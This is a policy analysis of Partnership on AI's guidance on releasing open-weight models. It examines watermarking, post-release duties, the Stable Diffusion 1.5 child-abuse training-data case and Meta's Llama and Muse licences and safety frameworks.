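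This research suggests that filtering training data, which only the developer can do and only before release, is the most durable safeguard available for dangerous scientific knowledge. PAI treats filtering and building durable safeguards as separate measures, and it discusses filtering mainly as a way to remove abusive, private or copyrighted material.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that lets someone with the right tool recognise the output as AI-generated. A company that runs a model as a service can add the pattern as the model generates output. People who run an open-weight model themselves can skip that step, so its watermark has to be built into the weights. PAI said in July 2024 that this was not technically feasible for language models, and that no robust method existed for text even from closed models. It thought the prospects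 were better for images, audio and video.

That judgement is now out of date, though PAI was right about robustness. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues tested existing methods in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) and found that none reliably survived common changes to a model, such as fine-tuning or compression. Later methods do better. *MarkTune* (2025) describes a watermark trained into the weights that comes close to the quality of one added as the model generates text. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports a test in which a detector still caught 70% of watermarked text after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500, with a false alarm rate of 5%. The figures for the best alternatives were 48% and 23%.

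An attacker might instead erase the model's final layer and retrain it. *OpenStamp* (2026) found that the model was still very bad at predicting text after 800 million tokens of retraining, so removing a watermark this way would take a lot of compute. A developer can now put a watermark into the weights of a language model, but ordinary fine-tuning may wear it away even if nobody is trying to remove it.

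A fingerprint identifies the model itself. PAI suggests that developers embed one in the weights to help trace misuse, but warns that a determined person may find a way to remove it. Casper and colleagues also describe methods that compare models' weights to work out which models descend from which. These methods could help a developer enforce its licence against someone who publishes a derivative model under a new name, but they are of little use against someone who never shares the weights.

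### The five duties after release

**Monitoring.** PAI says application builders, who can see how people use their products, should monitor that use closely and act promptly on reports of misuse. Developers should follow public forums and social media and give users a clear way to raise concerns. A hub that runs models for users should monitor that use directly, while one that only offers files for download should follow up reports of abuse and make worrying models harder to find, especially those modified to do harm. Hubs are secondary actors for this measure, but PAI's instructions to them are as firm as those to developers.

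Srikumar and colleagues concede that a hub may have no feasible way to monitor models that people run on their own devices, and that developers and fine-tuners may see little of how others use their models. They add that monitoring costs money and must respect users' privacy. They also compare the debate over open models with the one over encrypted messaging, where studies found that services can limit abuse without reading messages. The comparison only partly supports relying on user reports, because a messaging company can still close accounts.

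**Incident reporting channels.** Hubs and application builders, like developers, should now give outsiders a secure way to report safety incidents and let their own staff report them, possibly with whistleblower protection. They "could" also contribute to shared records such as the AI Incident Database, which would help reveal problems that affect several companies. PAI notes that a channel works only if people know about it and are willing to use it.

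In 2023, a developer's baseline practices included notifying regulators and partners of critical incidents. The 2024 measure omits this duty, and PAI refers to the authorities only under enforcement. If a doctor told a software company that its assistant had recommended a dangerous dose, the company would have met the measure by having a channel that could receive the complaint. Only a general sentence under monitoring, which says that all actors should share information about problems they identify, would call on the company to pass the report to the makers of Meditron or Llama.

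**Enforcement.** Hubs and application builders should act against users who break their terms or misuse the models they host. The options PAI lists include warning the user, requiring changes to a project, making it harder to find through search, closing the account, and reporting severe cases to the authorities. The terms should state clearly which uses are acceptable and what happens to violators.

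Enforcement depends on logins, so PAI says it works better against registered users who upload models than against people who download them. A hub can suspend someone who uploads a model designed to make abusive images, but it may not know who has already downloaded the model. Developers have no role in this measure, even though they are usually the only ones who can enforce their licences.

**Decommissioning and incident response.** The 2024 report says hubs should now join developers in setting the criteria PAI proposed in 2023 for when to stop hosting a model or change its licence. It describes a policy to "recall" a model, but repeats PAI's 2023 concession about what others have already built. Unlike a car maker, which can write to registered owners during a recall, a developer often doesn't know who has its model.

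The title of this measure mentions incident response policies, but the description covers only decommissioning. The measure on safety for specific uses lists incident response, with a note that more follows, but no later measure describes what it should involve. PAI also dropped its 2023 recommendation to keep monitoring retired models for harm and security flaws. The list of actors omits application builders, although they, unlike developers and hubs, can switch off a working product for everyone who uses it.

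**Transparency reporting** is the most tentative of the five. Developers, hubs and application builders "could" help agree on a reporting standard and then publish regular reports on how people use their models and how often users break the rules. These reports would show how much misuse occurs and what companies do about it. In 2023, joining an effort to agree on a standard was part of the minimum for developers of Advanced models.

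PAI acknowledges that reporting on local use may be infeasible. It adds that nobody knows how many people prefer an online version, given the hardware and skill needed to run a model themselves. If most people use online versions, reports from the companies that run them would cover most of the activity. If not, the reports could make misuse look rarer than it is. PAI suggests that hubs rather than developers should consider publishing reports in such cases, which makes sense for hubs that run models. A hub that only serves files could count downloads and removals, but it could not report what people did with the models.

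### The November 2024 checklist

Partnership on AI carried all fifteen measures almost word for word into its November 2024 checklist for open Advanced models, including the sentence about watermarks. The only two changes to the list of actors concern hubs, which are no longer secondary actors for monitoring and now appear as both primary and secondary actors for incident reporting.

This is probably a copying error. The text on monitoring still includes instructions for hubs, and it makes little sense for an actor to support a measure it is already responsible for. Partnership on AI made a similar mistake in the checklist for closed Frontier models, where it printed the definition of restricted release in place of the one for closed development. The monitoring error still matters to anyone who uses the document as a checklist, because a hub that looked only for its own name would conclude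 that monitoring was not its job.

The three checklists also differ in form. The two for Frontier models separate baseline from recommended practices, while the one for open Advanced models names the actors but doesn't separate practices by level. The checklist for Frontier models behind an API includes a full set of post-release duties. The one for closed development has no post-release part, since the public never gets access to the model.

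None of the three checklists covers Frontier models with open weights, which arguably include agents such as Kimi K3. A hub that hosts such a model could reasonably use the checklist for Advanced models, because almost nothing PAI asks of hubs depends on how capable a model is.

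## Duties given to no one: the case of Stable Diffusion 1.5

PAI illustrates shared responsibility with the prevention of nonconsensual sexual images, in which everyone from the developer to the social network has a part. Srikumar and colleagues add that each actor's options depend on the incident, and that the steps do not always form a single chain. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator that people have used to make sexual images of children, is a real case to compare with this example.

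The case began well before PAI published its 2024 report, so it is not a fair test of whether companies follow PAI's advice. But it does show what work such an incident creates and how much of that work PAI assigned to someone.

### Abuse images in the training data

Runway, an AI company in New York, released Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. Several other organisations contributed to it, according to Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study on PAI's site. Runway built on earlier work with a research group at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU), and the company Stability AI supplied computing power. The training images came from LAION-5B, a dataset that the non-profit LAION assembled with funding from Stability AI and Hugging Face. The dataset contains more than five billion links to images on the web, but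 not the images themselves.

On 20 December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a study of the dataset by the Observatory's chief technologist (Thiel, 2023). Thiel looked for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) mainly by comparing digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images. He also searched for pictures similar to the matches. The researchers did not view the abuse images (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*). They reported the matches to child-protection organisations in the United States and Canada.

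The search found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. Forbes' *Stable Diffusion 1.5 Was Trained On Illegal Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) reported that the researchers thought the true number was far higher, because they had started only in September and had examined a small part of the dataset.

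It is less clear how much these images contributed to the model's abilities. A model trained on both adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two even if its training data contained no abuse images. Thiel thought the abuse images probably had some further influence, but not necessarily a drastic one. A developer would therefore have had to both remove known abuse images and keep pictures of children separate from sexual content, as PAI recommends. Evidently nobody did enough of either for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

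LAION, which made the dataset, was in a better position to check it than any one developer, since its check would have helped everyone who trained a model on the data. LAION said it had filtered out illegal content before releasing the dataset, but the filters missed a good deal of it. According to 404 Media, LAION's leaders were discussing in public chats as early as 2021 that the dataset might contain such material. PAI's map of the value chain lists LAION as an example of a data supplier, but none of the fifteen measures applies to data suppliers.

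LAION nevertheless acted faster than anyone else. It took its datasets down on 19 December 2023, the day before the study came out. On 30 August 2024, after working with Stanford and with child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada, it released a cleaned version with more than 2,000 links deleted (LAION, 2024).

Withdrawing a dataset has the same limits as withdrawing a model. Thorn later found what appeared to be a copy of LAION-5B on Hugging Face, under another user's account, and told the company. Hugging Face filed a report on the page, advised the user how to comply with its content policy, and eventually disabled access. This closely matches the moderation process PAI recommends for hubs, but it started only because an outside organisation went looking for the copy.

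### The call to withdraw the model

According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), the Stanford study also recommended that image generators trained on LAION-5B "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible". Forbes describes a narrower recommendation, covering only models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lack proper safeguards. If Forbes is right, a hub could keep a derivative model with proper safeguards, but someone would have to decide which safeguards were good enough.

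Thiel was more direct with the press. He said legitimate platforms could stop offering versions of the model for download (Fortune, 2023). He singled out Civitai, a hub popular with people who make AI pornography, which he said lacked measures to stop users making images of children.

Under the 2024 report, developers and hubs should both have responded. Both are responsible for deciding when to stop hosting a model, and hubs are also responsible for moderating what they host. However, people would need to agree on who the developer was to apply the first measure.

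### Two companies, one developer

Runway and Stability AI had disagreed over the model from the start. Just after Runway uploaded it to Hugging Face, Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. On behalf of Hugging Face, julien-c announced the request in *Legal issue(s)*, a public discussion on the model's page, and invited both companies to explain themselves there. Runway's chief executive replied that a Runway employee and an LMU researcher had developed Stable Diffusion and that there had been no breach, and thanked Stability AI for donating computing power. Stability AI then withdrew its request.

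When the Stanford study appeared fourteen months later, Stability AI distanced itself from the model. Its head of public policy told Forbes that Runway had released Stable Diffusion 1.5. The company also said it had filtered more explicit material out of the training data for newer versions. One of the safety commitments in Stability AI's *Stable Safety* covers versions of Stable Diffusion "developed exclusively by Stability AI", which would exclude version 1.5.

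A company can believe it owns part of a model that somebody else released, so these positions do not strictly contradict each other. PAI defines developers as those who train and distribute a model, which makes Runway the developer of version 1.5. Stability AI supplied computing power, which makes it another kind of actor that PAI includes on its map but gives no measures. Stability AI could therefore have fully accepted PAI's division of responsibility without having to do anything about Stable Diffusion 1.5.

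PAI's map gives "Stability AI's Stable Diffusion" as an example of a developer, without mentioning versions or Runway. A parent or police officer who used the map to find the company responsible for version 1.5 would have gone to Stability AI, which denied releasing it.

### Eight months to one removal

For eight months after the Stanford study, anyone could download the model from Runway's page on Hugging Face. The model had more than 6 million downloads in one month in the summer of 2024, which made it the most popular image generator on the site, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). At that rate, the total for the eight months would be about 50 million, although many of these downloads were probably programs fetching the same files again.

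David Evan Harris and David Willner, who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, asked Hugging Face why it still hosted the model. A spokesperson did not answer directly, but said the company did not tolerate child abuse material and encouraged people to use a safer version of Stable Diffusion. Harris also asked Runway. The model disappeared from Hugging Face days later, on 29 August 2024.

Hugging Face told the writers that it had not removed the model. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* confirms that Runway removed it. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained". The timing suggests that the questions had some effect, but Runway's statement did not mention child abuse, and the removal may have been planned, as Runway said.

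PAI foresaw part of this. Srikumar and colleagues say that journalists and other outsiders can investigate AI's effects and put pressure on companies, and they thank Harris among the people who attended their workshop or reviewed their text. In this case, outsiders did much more than apply pressure, since they found the abuse images, identified the model as a problem and looked for the companies that could withdraw it.

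Civitai kept the model, along with hundreds of derivatives. It told Harris and Willner that it did not know what data Runway had used to train the model, and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Thorn and Stanford had already published such evidence in June 2023, when they reported that offenders were using Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make abuse images.

Civitai had also committed in April 2024 to child-safety principles drawn up by Thorn and another non-profit, All Tech Is Human. Thorn describes a consensus among several leading companies and child-safety advocates that hubs should remove models able to produce such images, at least until someone adds safeguards. It cites a paper that Civitai, Hugging Face and Stability AI helped to write. So the companies shared a view of what should happen to a model like this one, but none of them had agreed to act first.

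### The copies

When Runway removed the model, it caused trouble for people who had nothing to do with abuse. Some software looked up settings on Runway's page whenever someone loaded a model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Nair warned users of Diffusers, a popular program library, that this would now fail unless they had already saved Runway's files. He suggested pointing the software to another model built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead. Saved copies went on working. Much ordinary work depended on the model, which is a reason for a developer to give notice before withdrawing one.

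New copies soon appeared on Hugging Face. An account with one member hosts a version last updated on 7 September 2024, nine days after the removal. In November 2025, Hugging Face displayed the figure 2.36 million beside it, probably the previous month's downloads. Another copy carries a notice, in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, that it is a mirror of Runway's page and is not connected with Runway. Hugging Face had not removed the original, so it had made no decision that would stop anyone from uploading the model again.

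A company that runs models for its customers has more control. According to DeepInfra's *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5*, the company has replaced the model with a newer one and now redirects customers' requests, but its stated reason was low usage.

### The unassigned duties

Following the case through PAI's measures leaves nine pieces of work without a clear owner.

| Duty | Closest provision in the 2024 report |
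|---|---|
| Decide that an incident is serious enough to act on | Developers and hubs each write their own criteria |
| Settle who the developer is when several organisations contributed | A general definition of developers |
| Find the makers of derivative models and warn them | All actors should share information about problems |
| Coordinate removal across hubs | Each hub moderates the models it hosts |
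| Enforce the licence | A note that usually only the rights holder or its agent can |
| Act by a deadline | None |
| Pay for the work | Notes that several measures are costly |
| Look after a model whose developer has left | Developers and hubs plan when to end support |
| Check datasets, donated computing power and the platforms where images spread | These actors are on the map but have no measures |

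**Seriousness.** LAION, Runway and Civitai all had access to the same study. LAION removed its datasets at once, Runway took 253 days to remove the model, and Civitai did not think the evidence called for removal. All three could have written the criteria PAI recommends and still reached these different results, because PAI doesn't say what the criteria should contain or whose findings should count. A hub could, for example, commit in advance to suspending a model while it investigates if a recognised child-protection organisation confirms the findings. Civitai's reply that it knew nothing about the training data would then not have justified keeping the model available during the investigation.

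Thorn found that offenders prefer versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 further trained on adult pornography, and that hobbyists and informal groups make most of these versions. Thorn thinks care by the original developers would have had limited effect unless the hobbyists had been careful too.

PAI gives no one the job of finding these fine-tuners. On the page of one derivative model, a user called muhammad-mujtaba-ai posted a notice titled *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*, which told others that Runway's version was gone and that they should use something else. The notice gave no reason, so a hobbyist reading it would have learned that a link was broken but not that the training data had contained abuse images. A hub is probably best placed to send a proper warning, since it can contact the people who upload to it. It could find many derivatives from their descriptions and some of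 the others by comparing weights.

**Removal across hubs.** Thorn saw no sign that GitHub or Civitai, or the people who had uploaded the model there, had also removed it. Runway could delete its own page on Hugging Face but not other people's pages. Hubs could share fingerprints of withdrawn model files, much as companies already share fingerprints of known abuse images. This would catch exact copies, like the mirrors on Hugging Face, but anyone could avoid detection by changing the weights slightly. Someone would also have to decide which files to list, which again raises the problem of who judges an incident serious.

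Runway released the model under a use-restricted licence, which is one of the measures PAI recommends. But PAI leaves enforcement to hubs and application builders, even though usually only the developer has the legal power to enforce the licence.

A model hub can still enforce its own terms of service, so the gap matters most when someone misuses a model without going through a hub. It was not even clear who held the rights to Stable Diffusion 1.5, given the dispute in 2022.

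The licence also makes withdrawal harder. In the discussion that julien-c had opened, a user quoted the licence's grant of a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable" right to reproduce and distribute the model, subject to its conditions. PAI suggests that a developer could respond to an incident by changing the licence to forbid further use, but a developer that has granted irrevocable rights can probably change the terms only for future versions. The people who put copies back on Hugging Face may have been entitled to do so.

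Runway's delay broke no rule in PAI's report, because the report sets no time limits. It also doesn't settle who should pay for the work.

In this case a university laboratory, a charity and two writers did much of the work. Thorn notes that hubs have a financial interest in continuing to offer models, and that looking for harmful ones costs them money. Companies also told Thorn that they did not know which models were affected and lacked tools to detect abuse images at scale. Thorn suggests that large institutions could release datasets they have checked and outsiders have audited. Hobbyists could then train models on clean data without needing detection tools themselves.

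After August 2024, Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had many users but no developer maintaining it. Runway could say that it had followed PAI's advice on ending support, but nobody was left to monitor the model or receive reports about it. Someone hosting a mirror might fix a broken file, but PAI has no category for people who host another organisation's abandoned model without changing it. If a child-protection group discovered a new problem with the model today, it would have to contact each hub separately.

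**Suppliers and platforms.** Stability AI could have made its donation of computing power conditional on checks of the training data. That would have been one of the easiest ways to prevent the harm, since training a model takes far more computing power than running it, and the supplier usually knows who the customer is. Once the weights were public, suppliers could do little, because people can run an image generator of this size at home.

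In December 2023, the social media analytics firm Graphika found dozens of websites that turn photographs of clothed people into nude images. Many used open-weight image generators, probably including Stable Diffusion. IEEE Spectrum reported that people could find such sites through Google and pay by credit card. PAI's map includes app stores and social networks but not search engines or payment companies, though either could make these businesses much less profitable.

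### Why responsibility lapses

Srikumar and colleagues warn that responsibilities can end up with no one, citing two studies from 2023. In *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers built systems out of ready-made parts, or made parts for others to use. They often felt that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were not theirs to answer, or felt powerless to act on them. They tended to see preventing harm as a job for people earlier or later in the supply chain.

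Modular design encourages this attitude because its purpose is to let people use a part without understanding how it works. An engineer who builds an application on an image generator saves months by not studying the training data, and can then regard that data as somebody else's business. Widder and Nafus conclude that guidelines should not assume anyone can oversee and control a whole system. They prefer to start from each person's position and ask what that person can do and whom they have obligations to.

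Cobbe, Veale and Singh argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that it is hard to hold any one organisation in the chain to account, because several jointly produce a result that none fully controls. Each can also see only a few steps up or down the chain, a limit the paper calls the "accountability horizon". A company may know its supplier and customer, for example, but not its supplier's supplier.

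The companies' answers about Stable Diffusion 1.5 fit both accounts fairly well. Stability AI pointed to Runway, as did Hugging Face after the removal. Civitai said it couldn't see the training data.

But limited visibility does not fully explain Civitai's position, since the Stanford study had been in the news for eight months by the time Civitai replied. Thorn's point about money is at least as important. A company in a long chain has a respectable reason to wait for someone else to act, and revenue from a popular model gives it a motive to do so. If this is right, the better documentation and increased communication that PAI recommends would remove some of the excuses for waiting but leave the financial motive unchanged.

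PAI knew this research well and thanks both Widder and Veale in its acknowledgements. It tried to address the problem they describe by dividing actors into four kinds. This works for tasks that one actor can do alone, such as filtering a dataset or adding a filter to an application, but most of the duties in the table above arise between actors or after one of them has left.

### Whether PAI should have gone further

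PAI could fairly reply that it presented the division only as an initial consensus from a workshop. A one-day meeting could hardly have settled who pays to enforce licences worldwide. PAI also asks in the report what further case studies would help.

This reply was stronger in July 2024 than it is now. In November 2024, PAI published Thorn's case study, which described much of this incident, yet that month it also carried the fifteen measures into its checklist almost unchanged. Thorn addressed its recommendations mainly to another PAI document, a framework on synthetic media, so PAI may not have read them as comments on the checklist. But PAI has not filled the gaps since.

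A better defence is that fixed duties could overwhelm small projects. A university group that publishes a model has no staff to trace thousands of derivatives or answer reports at night. The single member who keeps Stable Diffusion 1.5 available on Hugging Face would probably stop if PAI's standards for developers applied in full, and users would then get the files from someone less careful. Heavy duties might also encourage people to release models anonymously.

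That is a good argument against giving every duty to every developer, but it is much weaker for companies with paying customers or large investors. Runway, Stability AI, Hugging Face and Civitai were all companies. PAI could have asked only large hubs to answer a complaint from a child-protection organisation within a set number of days, to give reasons if they keep the model, and to notify people who have uploaded derivatives. A hobbyist would only have to read a message. Hugging Face already did something similar when Thorn told it about the copy of LAION-5B.

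## Meta's Llama models

Meta's record is a more direct test of PAI's guidance than the Stable Diffusion case, because Meta helped shape the guidance and few developers can have known better what PAI was asking for. The committee that guided the work from the start included experts from Meta, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI Is Collaboratively Developing Shared Protocols for Large-Scale AI Model Safety*. Harrison Rudolph of Meta then joined the working group, and Joelle Pineau, who praised the result, held senior posts at both Meta and PAI.

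Llama is a family of language models whose weights Meta began releasing in 2023. Meta started a new family, Muse, in April 2026 but still offers Llama 3 and Llama 4.

### The licence

Meta wrote its own licence for Llama instead of using a standard open-source one. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* includes the acceptable use policy, so anyone who breaks the policy also breaks the licence. PAI counts use-restricted licences like this one among its baseline practices for open Advanced models.

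Meta's use policy applies to people further along the value chain. Under the *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, users promise not to engage in a list of harmful uses or "allow others" to do so. In the Llama 3 version, Meta also forbids users to present the model's output as human work or to hide known dangers of their system from end users. PAI gave fine-tuners mostly secondary roles, but Meta's terms bind them as much as any other user.

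Meta also sets naming rules, which it explains in the *Troubleshooting & FAQ* on its developer site. A company that builds a product on Llama must display the words "Built with Llama". Anyone who uses a recent Llama model to train another model, and then distributes the result, must begin the new model's name with "Llama". Meta probably made these rules for the sake of its brand, but they also make derivatives easier to find when developers follow them. That would help if Meta ever needed to warn those developers about a fault, a job that PAI didn't assign to anyone.

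One purely commercial clause requires companies to get separate permission from Meta if their products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. This is easy to enforce because very few companies are that large and all of them are well known. The safety rules are harder to enforce because they apply to everyone, including people Meta will never identify.

### The five duties after release

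The table sets what Meta offers for Llama beside what PAI asks of a developer.

| Duty | What Meta offers | Compared with PAI's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A public GitHub page and a feedback form | Roughly matches, though Meta does not explain how it responds |
| Incident reporting channels | Four channels, listed in the use policies | Matches for outsiders, though one channel is public |
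| Enforcement | A binding use policy and an email address for reporting violations | Goes further, since PAI gives developers no role here |
| Decommissioning and incident response | A replacement for one older model, but no withdrawal criteria in the FAQ | Falls short |
| Transparency reporting | No figures on violations in the FAQ or the use policies | Meets no more than the minimum |

Meta does best on reporting channels. Its Llama 3 policy lists a GitHub page for faults in the model, a form for risky output, a page for bugs and security concerns, and an email address for breaches of the policy. The security page belongs to Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. The Llama 4 policy lists the same four channels, according to a copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public collection of software licences. However, PAI asks for secure channels, and anyone can read a GitHub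 page, so it would be a poor place to report a way of getting Llama to help with a weapon.

Meta sets similar rules for downloaded Llama models and for those on its hosted service, but downloaded copies are much harder to monitor. Meta states that it cannot see their prompts or answers unless users share them with the company or publish them. On the hosted service, according to Meta's *Llama API Data Commitments*, the company uses customers' prompts and the model's answers to check that customers are following its policy.

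Meta publishes Llama Guard, a separate model that flags unsafe prompts and answers, for people who run Llama themselves. It helps companies that want a safe chatbot but have no staff to build a filter. It doesn't stop people from deliberately using Llama to produce unsafe content, because installing it is optional.

Meta's download process no longer seems to offer Llama 3.1 70B, which is the closest thing to a withdrawal in Meta's FAQ. Meta tells people looking for the model that Llama 3.3 70B is a "high-performance replacement". This looks like ordinary product management, and Meta gives no criteria in the FAQ for withdrawing a model. To withdraw one for safety reasons, Meta would also need the cooperation of other distributors. It lists twelve in the FAQ, including Amazon and Hugging Face, and says there are many others.

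Meta also does not report there how many complaints it receives by email or what it does about them. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a survey for PAI, Pratt and Tanjaya cite Llama's feedback form as an example of collecting feedback but found little evidence that developers publish summaries of their monitoring results. PAI does not include such reports in its minimum, so Meta can omit them and still be within the guidance.

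### A Chinese military model built on Llama

In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a model they had made by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. They meant it to gather and process military intelligence, and hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command decisions. Two of their three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported on the paper for Reuters that November in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. They also found a paper by two researchers at a state aviation company on using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare, and another paper on using Llama in police work.

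Meta's policy forbade use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised and contrary to the policy. There is some doubt about which version of the terms applied, because Pomfret and Pang identify the model as Llama 2 but give its release date as February 2023, when Meta released the original Llama. Meta released Llama 2 in July under a new licence.

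Pineau questioned how much the researchers had achieved with only 100,000 military dialogue records, which she called "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most such models. Her point is fair about how much ChatBIT could have learned about warfare, but less reassuring about open weights, because fine-tuning needs little data once someone else has done the expensive training. The researchers said ChatBIT had outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this. Reuters could not confirm its abilities, and the paper did not specify whether anyone had put it into service.

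Meta could do very little. It could terminate the licence, which would oblige the researchers to delete the model, but it could not check whether they had. It could sue, but a court order against part of the Chinese military would be hard to get and even harder to enforce. It could refuse the researchers further downloads, but many other people had copies. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, made the same general point in a commentary, writing that Meta prohibits military applications but anyone can modify a released model for them.

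PAI's division of responsibility would not have helped much either. It assigns enforcement to hubs and application builders, and a laboratory that runs a model on its own computers needs neither. Reuters learned about ChatBIT because its makers had published a paper, and a military laboratory that published nothing would probably have escaped notice.

Meta also makes exceptions to the ban. A few days after the Reuters report, it announced that it was making Llama available to US defence agencies and their contractors. In its FAQ, Meta invites government agencies with a prohibited use to apply for permission, and it considers requests case by case. The ban therefore lets Meta choose which armed forces it supports, but it restrains only those that ask for permission.

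How much harm Meta's openness did here is a separate question. If Meta had offered Llama only through an API, it could have refused Chinese military customers, or at least closed their accounts on discovering them. But China's army has needed Llama less and less since then. Lambert (2026) estimated in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without two American releases that October, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. The case for withholding Llama from Chinese researchers is now weak under the marginal risk test.

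### From Llama to Muse

Meta stopped publishing the weights of its newest models in April 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta kept the first Muse Spark proprietary, a departure from its practice with Llama, though it hoped to open later versions. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) noted that Llama's reception had been middling. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that the Muse family would include new open models.

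Meta released the first, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August. It has 30 billion parameters and was trained partly to imitate Muse Spark's output. According to Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026), its licence is Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict what people use the software for. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that Meta planned more such releases and that Zuckerberg wanted lower US barriers for open models so that they could compete better with Chinese ones.

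On this point Meta has moved away from PAI's minimum for open models that generate text. This may matter little in practice, since ChatBIT shows that use restrictions do little to stop a determined user. But a company with lawyers might well have obeyed the old terms, and Meta has also given up its contractual power to restrict those users.

Meta's next open release was much larger. On 15 October 2026 it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Meta went back to writing its own licence, with "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Meta has only partly returned to openness, although Chen (2026) treated the release as a return in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*.

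Meta published the weights of its best models with Llama 2 and Llama 3. Muse Spark Open, however, is weaker than Muse Wonder, which Meta had released three days earlier, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026). Muse Wonder cannot have had open weights at that point, since Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model. Muse Spark Open is version 1.2 of Muse Spark, according to the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta had already released version 1.3 in early September without saying whether it would open the weights, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

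This order of events resembles the staged release that PAI recommends. Meta's developer site already listed Muse Spark 1.2 in August, so people had used the model for at least six weeks before Meta gave up control of it. Delaying the release is also good business, because a company can sell access to its best model while giving away an older one. Meta did not present the delay as a safety measure in its October announcement.

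Meta seems to have quietly retired its older Llama models. In late summer 2026, the menu on its *Muse Spark 1.3* page still linked to Llama 3 and Llama 4, a set of protective tools and a guide for application builders. The FAQ still covered Llama 2's licence. Unlike Stable Diffusion 1.5, the Llama models still have an owner that lists an address for complaints. But Meta doesn't say in the FAQ how long it will maintain them.

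### What Meta's safety frameworks cover

Meta has also published its own rules for deciding which models to release. The first version, the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, set levels of risk at which Meta would withhold a model or stop developing it. In April 2026 Meta replaced it with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and, for the first time, loss of control over an AI system. Meta applies the same standards to open models, models behind an API and closed ones. By October it was calling its rules the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

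These frameworks govern the decision to release a model, while PAI's five duties begin after release. In its Muse Spark Open announcement, for example, Meta reports that the model met the framework's thresholds for release and received extra safety training because its weights would be public. Meta also promises a full evaluation report. It does not explain how it will monitor the model, where people should report incidents or what would lead it to withdraw the weights. It does invite people to use Hugging Face's forums to show what they have built, and Meta could at least read about problems there.

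The extra training matters because the first Muse Spark had probably reached Meta's "high risk" category for chemical and biological weapons before the company added safeguards, according to its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*. Meta considered the remaining risk acceptable with several layers of safeguards, including training to refuse dangerous requests. That judgement was about a model running inside Meta AI, the company's chatbot, where users cannot alter the weights or switch off a filter.

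Neither limit applies to Muse Spark Open. The team behind PyTorch, a popular AI software library, has published tools for training the model further. Meta advertises that it runs on two Apple desktop computers, so a user could run it unobserved without a data centre. None of this proves that Muse Spark Open is dangerous. It is a later version, and Meta may have removed hazardous material from its training data, which would be much harder to undo. Meta says its results show "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", but that does not show what the model can do after someone has tried to strip its safeguards, which is the important question about this release.

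Meta would have found little in PAI's documents about what to do next. It built Muse Spark Open for agentic work and ran it through its own coding tool, Muse Code. On a strict reading, the model therefore falls, like Kimi K3, into the one combination for which PAI wrote no guidelines.

### Whether PAI's guidance made a difference

Much of what Meta does for Llama matches the guidance, but the dates suggest the guidance was not the reason. Meta published the Llama 2 use policy in July 2023, three months before PAI released the first version of its guidance. That policy already listed a GitHub page, a feedback form, the bug bounty page and an email address for reporting violations. Later Llama policies largely kept this arrangement.

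Meta's practices may have influenced PAI's guidance, rather than the reverse. Meta already had a use-restricted licence and a GitHub page for feedback before PAI recommended such things, and a working group that includes developers' staff will tend to describe practices that those developers find workable. Meta's compliance is therefore weak evidence that PAI changed anything, though the practices may still be good and other companies could learn from them.

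Meta's documents offer little support for a stronger claim. The Llama FAQ and the Muse Spark Open announcement do not mention PAI. The Llama 3 model card mentions it only as one of several consortia in which Meta is active, alongside the AI Alliance and MLCommons. Meta could have acknowledged its membership without having read the guidance.

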